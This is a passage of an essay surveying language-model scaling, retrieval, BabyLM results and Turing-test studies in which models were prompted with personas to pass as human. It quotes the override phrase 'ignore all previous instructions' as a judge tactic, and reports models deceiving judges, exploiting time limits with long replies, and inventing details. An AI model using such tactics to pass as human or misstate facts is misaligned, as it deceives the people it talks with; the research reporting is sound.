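With the corrected constants, one can calculate how much error comes from each source. GPT-3 and two models from Hoffmann and colleagues' laboratory, Gopher and Chinchilla, appear here with an imaginary small model that learns from a very large library:

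| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| Small model | 1 billion | 15 trillion | 0.357 | 0.032 |

Ten times more text would have lowered GPT-3's error by 0.075 nats, while even an infinite number of parameters would have lowered it by only 0.059. For the small model, ten times more parameters would lower the error by 0.197 nats, but ten times more text would lower it by just 0.018.

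Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation as Gopher. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, and so less room for facts, but it was trained on more than four times as much text. It did better on tests of knowledge. Without looking anything up, it correctly answered 73.2 percent of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, compared with Gopher's 63.6 percent. On exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0. It also did better on questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, though it got only 43.6 percent of them right without examples to imitate.

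Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the exam subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Three of these depend more on reasoning than on recalling facts, so size may matter more for reasoning, but four subjects are too few to be sure. The comparison is also imperfect, because Hoffmann and colleagues changed how the training program adjusts parameters and made small changes to the tokens.

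Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter, and smaller models are often trained on far more. The ratio is not well defined for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 21 tokens for each parameter it stores, but about 670 for each one it uses on a given token. Besiroglu and colleagues also mention research in which better text lowered the best ratio. The formula also leaves out gains from the later stages of training and from working longer on a reply.

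### A century to learn, a moment to reply

By the rule above, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³

A machine running at 10¹⁴ operations per second, Moravec's figure for the brain, would need about 100 years to train GPT-3. But GPT-3 needs only about 2 × 175 billion = 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write one token, so the same machine could write over 200 tokens a second, far faster than anybody can read. This ignores the time spent fetching the parameters from memory, which often slows real machines.

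Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes 6 × N × D operations, and writing one token takes 2 × N. Whatever its size, a model therefore takes as much computation to train as it would to write three times the length of its training text. For machines that learn by reading, the shortage of computing power mattered mainly because it limited how much knowledge they could acquire. Both Moravec, who said that computers were too slow, and the knowledge camp, who said that machines lacked knowledge, were right.

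### What could someone have done in 1998?

In 1998, the year of Moravec's best-known estimate, the largest supercomputers managed about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per second, counting one instruction as one FLOP. With GPT-3's trained parameters and enough memory to hold them, such a machine could have written eight or nine tokens a second, which is faster than people talk. But training GPT-3 on it would have taken about 3,300 years, even if researchers had known today's methods.

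Most researchers did not have a supercomputer. On an ordinary computer of 100 MIPS, GPT-3 would have needed about an hour for each token, so they had too little computing power for replying as well as for reading, at least with a model of this size.

The researcher could have trained a smaller model. By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model with a billion parameters should be trained on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The supercomputer could have done that in about fifteen months if it had done nothing else. According to the scaling law, the model would have had a perplexity of about 12.5, compared with 7.5 for GPT-3. It might have written somewhat like OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, which had 1.5 billion parameters and produced fluent paragraphs but often strayed from the subject.

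The supply of digital text was a second limit. In 1998 the founders of Google reported that their prototype search engine had collected 24 million web pages, or about 148 gigabytes. At four bytes per token that is 37 billion tokens, though much of it was formatting code. The researcher might barely have found the 20 billion tokens for the small model, but this collection held at most an eighth of what GPT-3 learned from. Text would have become the main limit if computers had been a few hundred times faster.

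The design of the models also mattered. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a design from 2017 in which the calculation for each token draws directly on the tokens before it. Earlier networks read a text one token at a time, keeping a running summary. Each step had to wait for the one before, so thousands of processors could not work on the same passage at once. In training, a transformer processes all the tokens of a passage together. Much of its advantage therefore comes from being able to use more computing power, and it would have been less useful on a small machine.

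The newer design, the transformer, does not make up for a lack of text either. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) discusses an experiment in which transformers and older networks learned from 9.6 million words of conversation with children. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Neither kind of network learned to follow sentence structure in this way.

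Human feedback is the weakest rival explanation for where the knowledge came from, because Gopher and Chinchilla answered the factual questions above after being trained only to predict text. Feedback does help explain why millions of people began talking to language models only in late 2022, since GPT-3 already had much of the necessary knowledge more than two years earlier.

### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

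A year before GPT-3, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years of research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had always worked best in the end. Researchers tend to assume their computing power will stay the same, which would make building in their own knowledge almost the only way to improve a program. This approach works at first, but progress levels off while computing keeps getting cheaper.

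Sutton gave examples from games, speech and vision. Chess researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat Kasparov, and Go researchers had the same experience twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows. He wanted machines "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

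The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Networks that label images work well because people designed them to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. Learning to do this from examples would have required vastly more training. One such network mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a speed-limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red. Brooks sees correcting such errors with more labelled examples as just another way for people to put knowledge in.

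He also objected to the resources that neural networks required. Only very large companies could afford the training, and chips were improving more slowly. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Chips built for one kind of network would save power but would have to be redesigned for the next. Networks also needed millions of examples to learn what people often learn from a handful.

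Language models weaken Brooks's point about labels, because the next word in a text serves as the label and nobody has to add one. But people wrote the text, so the models still depend on a huge amount of human work, most of it done without machines in mind. The models therefore support Sutton only in part. Learning did beat knowledge entered by hand, as he would have predicted, but the models mostly learned what people had already discovered.

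Brooks was right that training would become too expensive for universities. He thought the spending could not last, but so far the large companies have kept paying. His remark about how few examples people need to learn from has held up best.

### What a child hears

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. A person might encounter roughly 100 million words in their first 13 years, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. Bazin and colleagues cite studies in which children handle grammar much like adults by age five, after about 50 million words. Assuming three words for every four tokens, GPT-3 was trained on about 4,500 times as many words as a five-year-old encounters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 500,000 times as many. Some of this difference is expected, since the models also learn law, chemistry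 and dozens of languages.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition since 2023, tests how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words and may use almost any design. The main grammar test uses pairs of sentences in which only one is correct, and a model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model, GPT-BERT, got 81 percent of the pairs right after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people get nearly 90 percent right.

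*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives settings for the larger version of GPT-BERT that imply a training run of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The supercomputer of 1998 could have done this in under five days. If people had known the method, they could therefore have used that year's largest machines to train a model that learned much of English grammar.

In Charpentier and colleagues' results, the models stayed below 60 percent on a test of everyday knowledge where guessing gets half the answers right. The report also describes research in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, such as staying relevant. Even in grammar, the models had weaknesses that the average score doesn't show. Bazin and colleagues found that models did little better than chance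 on forming questions like the one about the smiling boy, and that increasing the training text from 10 to 50 million words did not help.

Perhaps the models simply had the wrong kind of input. Researchers have tried several ways to make it more like a child's, with little success:

- **Speech to children.** Models learned as much grammar from 4.3 million words of Wikipedia as from the same amount of conversation with children, Bazin and colleagues report, and other comparisons gave mixed results.
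- **Pictures.** Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, say that no entry that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' own reference models.
- **A teacher.** Gul and colleagues also say that no entry that learned from a larger model's feedback beat the best text-only entries.

Rewriting the text has worked better. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, used a large language model to summarise and translate the English training text for the new multilingual contest. With this and other changes, they scored 11 points above their starting point and were in first place when they submitted their paper. But the large model had been trained on far more text than any child encounters, and its summaries and translations may have passed some of what it learned to the small model.

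Bazin and colleagues infer that children and language models learn in different ways. They claim only that language models have not refuted the linguist Noam Chomsky, who has argued that children are born with rules of grammar, not that they have proved him right. The comparison even favours the models in one respect, because they may go through their text ten times, while a child hears most sentences once.

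The method matters a great deal when text is scarce. The most successful entries in the 2025 competition changed the model's design or its training exercise. In the text-only contests, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between how much computation entrants used and how well they scored, although more passes through the text had helped the year before.

A child's method may need a lot of computation. Gul and colleagues think it unlikely that BabyLM entries use more computation than a child's brain does. By Moravec's figure, the brain of a six-year-old who has been awake for 100 million seconds has carried out about 10²² operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as it takes to train GPT-BERT. Much of that goes into seeing and moving, and Moravec's figure could be wrong by a large factor. But if it is roughly right, a programmer who knew the child's method in 1998 would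 have had plenty of text but would have needed about a century to run the method on that year's supercomputer.

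## Can knowledge and computation be separated inside a present-day system?

A language model stores its knowledge in the same parameters it uses for its calculations. A larger model has more room for facts, but it also does more arithmetic for every token, so one can't tell from a better score which of the two helped. Researchers have come closer to a controlled test by building systems that let them change one resource while holding the other nearly fixed.

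### Size and lookup in dialogue

Most of these experiments use quiz or exam questions, but an early exception, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), measured dialogue. Google trained models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters on public conversations and web pages. Paid raters read short conversations and judged each model's next reply. A reply was sensible if it fitted the context and did not contradict anything said earlier, and specific if it suited that conversation in particular. Groundedness was the share of replies making claims about the world whose claims a reliable source supported. Being sensible is a low bar, since a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70 percent.

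| Version of LaMDA | Sensible (%) | Specific (%) | Grounded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 76.6 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| 8 billion | 79.1 | 46.5 | 47.1 |
| 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 57.9 |
| 137 billion, after training on ratings | 92.8 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| 137 billion, after training on ratings and with lookup | 92.3 | 79.0 | 73.2 |

Thoppilan and colleagues conclude that size alone improves the quality of dialogue but does less for factual grounding. In percentage points, however, groundedness improved more, rising by 13 while sensibleness rose by less than 4. But even the largest model, before any further training, made unsupported claims in 42 percent of its factual replies, far more than people with a search engine. The first three rows also don't isolate the effect of size, because the largest model was trained on about six times as much text as the smallest.

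The version with lookup first drafts a reply. It then writes a search query, receives a snippet of text, and either searches again or rewrites the draft. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Miró. Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, but Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. Two searches found no support for the claim, and the model replaced it with the fact that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement. The model had learned this procedure from conversations in which people researched the claims themselves.

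Lookup accounts for about a third of the improvement in the largest model's groundedness. Training on ratings had already added 10 points, although it supplied hardly any new facts. The model probably had many of the facts already and learned to prefer replies that used them. With both lookup and further training, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 64.6 percent groundedness, more than the 137-billion-parameter model with neither.

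### A library beside the model

LaMDA's search tool is an example of *retrieval*, which means looking up text in an outside store while composing an answer. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, went further and made retrieval part of how a model predicts every passage. Their model, RETRO, had 7.5 billion parameters and a store of 1.75 trillion tokens. It works like this:

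1. A separate network converts each passage of 64 tokens in the store into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar lists.
2. The program converts each 64-token passage of the current text in the same way and finds the stored passages with the closest lists, which takes about 10 milliseconds.
3. The model receives those passages, along with the text that followed each of them in its original document, and uses them to predict the next 64 tokens.

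RETRO predicted most kinds of text in a large test collection better than two models without a store, the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 and the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Adding the store to a model improved prediction about as much as making the model ten times larger. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, RETRO answered 45.5 percent correctly, compared with 30.4 percent for a model of nearly the same size without a store. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reported in *Atlas* that their retrieval model beat a 540-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions by 3 percentage points with a fiftieth of the parameters.

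Some of RETRO's gain came from copying. On one set of Wikipedia articles, retrieval from the full store reduced perplexity from 23 to 4, which Borgeaud and colleagues attribute partly to test passages that were also in the store. RETRO did no better than the model without a store on mathematics problems. It also did no better on logs of online chat about the Ubuntu operating system, which are the closest of these texts to conversation.

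A store can help by supplying facts that were missing from the training text, or facts that were in it but that the model did not retain. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, tested the second possibility by using the same collection of text for training and retrieval. They trained five models with increasing amounts of computation and tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. On average, retrieval improved scores by the amount that would be expected from multiplying training computation by 4.9. For the most heavily trained model, the figure was 2.9. These figures exclude the computation needed to search the store and process the results.

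Training left much of the information in the text unused, especially rare facts. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, relied on memory alone, it answered 1.5 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. It answered 74 percent with retrieval and a second program that sorted the results by relevance.

Fang and colleagues found that retrieval was worth 6.2 times more training computation in science and mathematics, but only 2.5 times more in the humanities. If retrieval only supplied facts, one would expect it to help most in subjects that depend on recall. Fang and colleagues suggest that scientific and mathematical knowledge may be harder to absorb in training, and that reading the retrieved text may also let the model do more processing. If so, even an outside store doesn't cleanly separate knowledge from computation.

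*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic experiment so far, which varied model size, training text and store size separately. The models had 30 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 100 billion tokens. In the median case, a store with one token per parameter gave 91 percent of the largest improvement observed, and stores up to twenty times that size added little. RETRO was still improving with over 200 stored tokens per parameter, but it was predicting ordinary text, where a larger store is more likely to contain something it can copy, whereas Singh and colleagues measured how well models answered questions.

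They also found that a store of text the model had already seen in training gave 72 to 92 percent of the benefit of a store of new text. Retrieval raised the probability of the right answer more for small models with little training, but on multiple-choice tests it improved accuracy more for larger and better-trained models, because it did more to raise the right answer above the wrong ones. A model with more knowledge of its own can therefore make better use of the same store, so a store doesn't simply replace what a model learns in training.

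### A lookup table inside the model

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's attempt to separate memory from calculation within a model. A transformer processes each token in a series of stages, or layers, and appears to waste some of them working out what fixed phrases refer to, when looking them up would be quicker. In an experiment the paper reproduces, a model processed the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its internal state at the last word described a country after two layers, a royal title after four, and this particular princess only after six.

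Engram adds to the model a large table in which each row is a list of numbers learned in training. For every token, fixed formulas turn the last two tokens, and also the last three, into row numbers. The program reads those rows and passes them to the model at certain layers. Two unrelated phrases may share a row, and one phrase may have several meanings, so the model compares each row with the context and reduces that row's influence if the two do not match. Reading a few rows takes about the same work however many rows there are, so the table can grow without adding much computation per token.

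Cheng and colleagues tested how much of a model should consist of such a table. DeepSeek's models divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. The researchers removed some experts and used the freed parameters for the table, keeping the total number of parameters, the number used per token and the amount of training computation fixed.

Prediction error was lowest when the table had 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are idle for any given token. At about 60 percent, the model was only as good as one with no table, and beyond that it was worse. Even at the best point, error fell only slightly, from 1.725 to 1.711 in the larger of the two series. Every model in a series did the same amount of arithmetic per token, so the trade-off was between parameters that can take part in calculation and parameters that the model can only look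 up.

DeepSeek next trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens. One of them had 5.7 billion of its parameters in a table:

| Test | Without table (%) | With table (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
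| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

Surprisingly, the memory helped reasoning more than it helped recall. Cheng and colleagues explain that the table takes over the recognition of common phrases, which leaves more layers free for other work. To support this, they found that the internal state at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled the state at about layer 12 of the other model. The results come from DeepSeek's own tests of one model of each kind, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

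When they switched off the table in the finished model, it kept only 29 percent of its TriviaQA score but 81 to 93 percent of its scores on reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in a supplied text. They take this to confirm that the table is the main store of facts. But the model had learned to rely on the table, and removing it disturbs every later layer. The model trained without a table scored nearly as well on TriviaQA as the intact model, so training can store facts in other parts of a model.

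The separation lets the table sit in a computer's ordinary memory instead of the scarcer memory on its graphics processor. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the program can fetch rows before the model needs them. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed a smaller model by less than 3 percent.

### Do facts and reasoning need different models?

Developers usually use a scaling law for average prediction error to choose a model's size and amount of training text. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested whether the best choice is the same for every skill. They used nine training budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Within each budget, smaller models got more text, so that every model took the same computation to train. The models that did best on knowledge questions had more parameters and less text than the usual scaling law recommends,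 while those that did best on programming tasks, which stood in for reasoning, had fewer parameters and more text.

The training text could have caused this difference, because 58 percent of it was rich in facts and only 20 percent contained code. When Roberts and colleagues increased the share of code, the best model for programming became larger, so the mixture did matter. But when they compared equal shares of relevant text, knowledge still needed more parameters than programming. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. A programming rule can apply to thousands of programs, but knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help with anyone else's. Their suggestion fits the experiments in which models could store only a few bits per parameter.

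They had only enough computing power to vary the mixture at the smallest budget, and the difference between the skills was largest at low budgets. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 3,000 times as much computation to train as their largest models, so the effect may be weaker in current systems. Programming is also only one kind of reasoning, and the comparisons of Gopher with Chinchilla and of DeepSeek's two V4 models gave weak evidence for opposite answers to whether reasoning needs a large model.

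### Thinking longer about a fact

Many current models can write intermediate text before they answer, which developers call thinking or reasoning. This adds computation without changing what the model has stored. It helps in mathematics, where one step leads to another. Computation can also be added by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Fang and colleagues found that this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of mathematics problems from 48.7 to 55.9 percent. They give no such score for SimpleQA and say the method does not help there because the test is purely factual.

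*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that thinking helps models recall facts that cannot be worked out by reasoning, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 15 percent of the facts they had not stored. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it improved recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. A model that answers wrongly without thinking may therefore still have the fact stored, and some apparent shortages of knowledge are partly shortages of computation.

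*Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two reasons for the effect. Each extra token gives the model another round of calculation, which helps regardless of what the token is. Writing down related facts also helps the model recall the one it needs, much as remembering a classmate's name may bring back the teacher's. This works better if the related facts are true, and choosing chains of reasoning without false statements made the final answers more accurate.

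However, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models and found that, for most of them, longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce false claims. GPT-5 mini made more false claims when it thought for longer, and models sometimes invented details to support their first guess. These findings conflict less with the 2026 results than they appear to, because the 2026 experiments compared thinking with no thinking, while this paper mostly compared longer thinking with shorter. A little thinking may be enough to find a stored fact, so that thinking for longer does not help.

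On reasoning tasks, too, longer thinking helps only up to a point. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that prompting models to continue with phrases such as "Wait" improved results at first and then made them worse. It proposes using the same computation for several separate attempts instead. All these measurements are of models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use long thinking better.

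### Knowing what to look up

Apart from LaMDA's ratings, nearly all this evidence comes from questions that have one short correct answer and show what to search for. In conversation, people don't say which of their remarks depend on a fact. If a program interprets "pen" in "The box was in the pen" as a writing pen, nothing prompts it to look up the sizes of pens. A search for that sentence would now find Bar-Hillel's explanation, but a judge could easily make up a similar sentence.

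A model that finds a fact must also keep using it. A user asked LaMDA when the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon, and it replied, with a source, that there was no evidence he had. A few messages later, it said that he had brought back samples of moon rock. The correct information was already in the conversation, so another search would have added nothing. Such a mistake would rarely show up in LaMDA's main ratings, because raters judged one reply after at most three turns.

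SimpleQA, where retrieval helped most, also poorly represents the knowledge that conversation needs. A judge in Turing's game would not expect a stranger to know 74 percent of the answers, and might take such a score as a sign of a machine. Ordinary conversation requires knowledge such as the usual size of a toy box, which is much harder to move into an outside store because a model needs it to understand the remark that would prompt the search.

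## Have machines reached human-level conversation?

A judge in a Turing test looks for the answers a person would give, whereas a quiz rewards correct ones. Several research groups have run Turing tests with language models, with very different results. In one, the machine deceived one judge out of 37. In another, judges picked the machine as the human over a real person in nearly three games out of four. These results can't be compared without knowing how the researchers set up each test.

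### What makes a test hard

In a two-party test, the judge chats with one partner and then decides whether it was a person. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used this design with five-minute conversations. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person 54 percent of the time and ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword program, 22 percent of the time. Real people convinced the judges more often than GPT-4 did.

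Such figures depend on how suspicious the judges are, since a judge could trust everybody and accept every machine, or trust nobody and reject people too. In a three-party test, the judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and knows that there is one of each, so general suspicion makes no difference. The judge can also put the same question to both and compare the replies. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, add that success in this design means more, because judges who choose the machine half the time when a real person is the alternative can't tell the two apart.

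A judge with more time can ask more questions and has more chances to notice a contradiction. In a three-party test, the judge also has to divide the time between two conversations. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a machine can exploit a fixed time limit by writing long replies, which leave less time for questions.

Who takes part also matters. Turing said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines, which makes the machine's task easier. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria suggest in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) that the human witness could be an expert, such as a programmer, whom the machine would have to match. Paying participants may make them try harder. In the experiment in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), judges had to recognise somebody they knew. A judge who chose correctly and the person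 recognised each earned $5, while a human impersonator who fooled the judge earned $10.

The machine's makers can also choose whom it pretends to be. If the character is very young or writing in a foreign language, the judge can attribute its mistakes to age or language, much as ELIZA's role as a psychiatrist excused its lack of knowledge.

### The early contests

The Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019, gave a bronze medal each year to the program that judges found most humanlike. It also offered $25,000 for a program that fooled half the judges in a three-party test and $100,000 for one that passed a version requiring a robot body. Temtsin and colleagues report that nobody won either of these larger prizes, although the organisers tried conversations of 5 to 25 minutes. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that the first bronze medallist misled judges partly by imitating typing errors.

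In 2014 the organisers of an event marking the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed his test. It played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled 33 percent of the judges. They based the claim on Turing's 70 percent forecast, which was not his criterion for passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the trial was also far too small to show how an average judge would do. If a program fools ten of thirty judges, its true success rate could plausibly be from 19 to 51 percent.

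### Two studies of five-minute conversations

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported in March 2025 that language models had passed a three-party test (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen, 2025). They published the peer-reviewed paper, with an additional experiment, in May 2026. They ran the original experiment twice, first with 126 psychology students from their university and then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They registered their hypotheses before each run, so they could not change them to suit the results.

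Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chats side by side and sent the first message in each. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length. After five minutes or less, the judge had to say which partner was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 rounds, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

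The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its older GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and a version of ELIZA. Before each conversation, the language models received written instructions, called a prompt. In the basic prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. They also included facts that the human participants would know, such as the rules, recent news, and the students' courses or the pay on Prolific. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama received a longer prompt with the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked these two models and this persona after trying seven models and five prompts in a preliminary study.

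| Machine | Games | Students chose it (%) | Prolific users chose it (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 247 | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 123 | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 141 | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 133 | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 125 | 17 | 25 | 21 |

The benchmark is 50 percent because judges who can't tell the partners apart will pick the machine in half of the games. Careless judges who guess would also produce 50 percent, with any machine. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and judges picked it in 23 percent of its games, so they could usually spot a weak program. A score near the benchmark does not prove equality. Llama's 45 percent among the students comes from 108 games and is compatible with a true rate from 36 to 55 percent.

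Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, so they would have been right more often if they had reversed all their verdicts. This suggests they noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and people but misread it. One could argue that GPT-4.5 was therefore distinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also vary in how human they seem, and that one of two human witnesses might regularly beat the other.

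### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61 percent of games. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, and asked directly whether the witness was human in 19 percent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, although most of Turing's examples did so.

The popular approaches did not work especially well. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because language models can learn from all that people have written about falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a well-known way of making a language model drop its role. But few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

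When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style, such as a typing error. Their verdicts tended to be more accurate when they relied on how directly a witness handled questions or on what the witness didn't know. A witness who didn't know something "any AI should know" was likely to be the person. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they did not think a machine would be so rude or sarcastic.

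The students judged more accurately than the Prolific users. Jones and Bergen suggest this was because the students had more in common with the human witnesses and could ask about places to eat on campus. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student in 69 percent of games. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably made people better judges.

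### Turing's forecast

Turing forecast that by 2000, judges would be right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes. The programs entered for the Loebner Prize were nowhere near that level in 2000. The forecast came true about 25 years late, in Jones and Bergen's experiments, where judges were right 64 percent of the time with GPT-4.5 and 62 percent with Llama, even when the models were given no persona. Counting only the students, both models fell just short without a persona.

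Turing's standard was also lower than it sounds. Prolific users identified ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, correctly in 73 percent of games, only three points above his limit of 70 percent. His storage estimate of 10⁹ bits was too low for the machines that succeeded. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, roughly 6,500 times his estimate.

### What the persona changed

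With the persona, GPT-4.5's score rose from 36 to 73 percent and Llama's from 38 to 56 percent. Each model had the same parameters, and so the same stored knowledge, with or without the persona. It also did nearly the same computation for each token, apart from reading a longer prompt. Something other than computing power or world knowledge must therefore have limited the models' scores without the persona.

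The persona discouraged the models from showing what they knew. In their 2025 prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it did not have expansive world knowledge, and Temtsin and colleagues quote the line "You're pretty bad at math" from the prompt used in the earlier two-party tests. The models needed a description of how an ordinary person behaves in a chat with a stranger. Bergen explained in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear humanlike but may be less able to "figure out what it would take" to do so. The later stages of training probably contribute to the problem by teaching models to be thorough and polite assistants, since few strangers chat that way.

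The persona prompt also contains knowledge, supplied by people who had studied what judges look for, but the amount is tiny. By Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character, even a 500-word prompt would carry less than 3,000 bits, while Llama 3.1 405B had already learned from more than 15 trillion tokens.

A newer model may not need people to tell it how to seem human. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. When they described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt, it wrote instructions for playing a Finn aged 18 to 35 who replies briefly, hesitates, sometimes forgets details, and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. Using this prompt, with an added instruction about the length of replies, the model deceived about half the judges. ChatGPT 5.2 could thus produce a usable description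 of what seems human when asked. The researchers did not test the model without a persona, so the size of the persona's effect is unknown.

GPT-4.5 could play an introverted young person only because training had already taught it how such people write and what they talk about, so the persona comparison does not show that computing power and knowledge are unimportant. The same prompt would do nothing for ELIZA, which can't follow it. Once a model can play a persona, a short instruction can improve its score more than additional facts would. Test scores can also be a poor measure of a model's computing power and knowledge. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, despite having vastly more of both.

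Researchers could test how much computing power and knowledge matter by giving the same persona to models of several sizes, all trained in the same way. If even the small models passed as human, size would matter little for short conversations with strangers.

### A test the machine failed

Temtsin and colleagues released their first results in January 2025, two months before Jones and Bergen, and reached the opposite conclusion. They wanted to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as exactly as possible, including his comparison with a man pretending to be a woman. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they held 37 games in which OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo posed as a student there and 37 in which a man posed as a woman.

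Judges and witnesses sat in separate rooms, practised with the chat software and then played one game each, with no time limit. Judges were right in 36 of the 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo, but in only 16 of the 37 with a man. GPT-4-Turbo therefore fell far short of Turing's original standard, which was the man's success rate at fooling judges.

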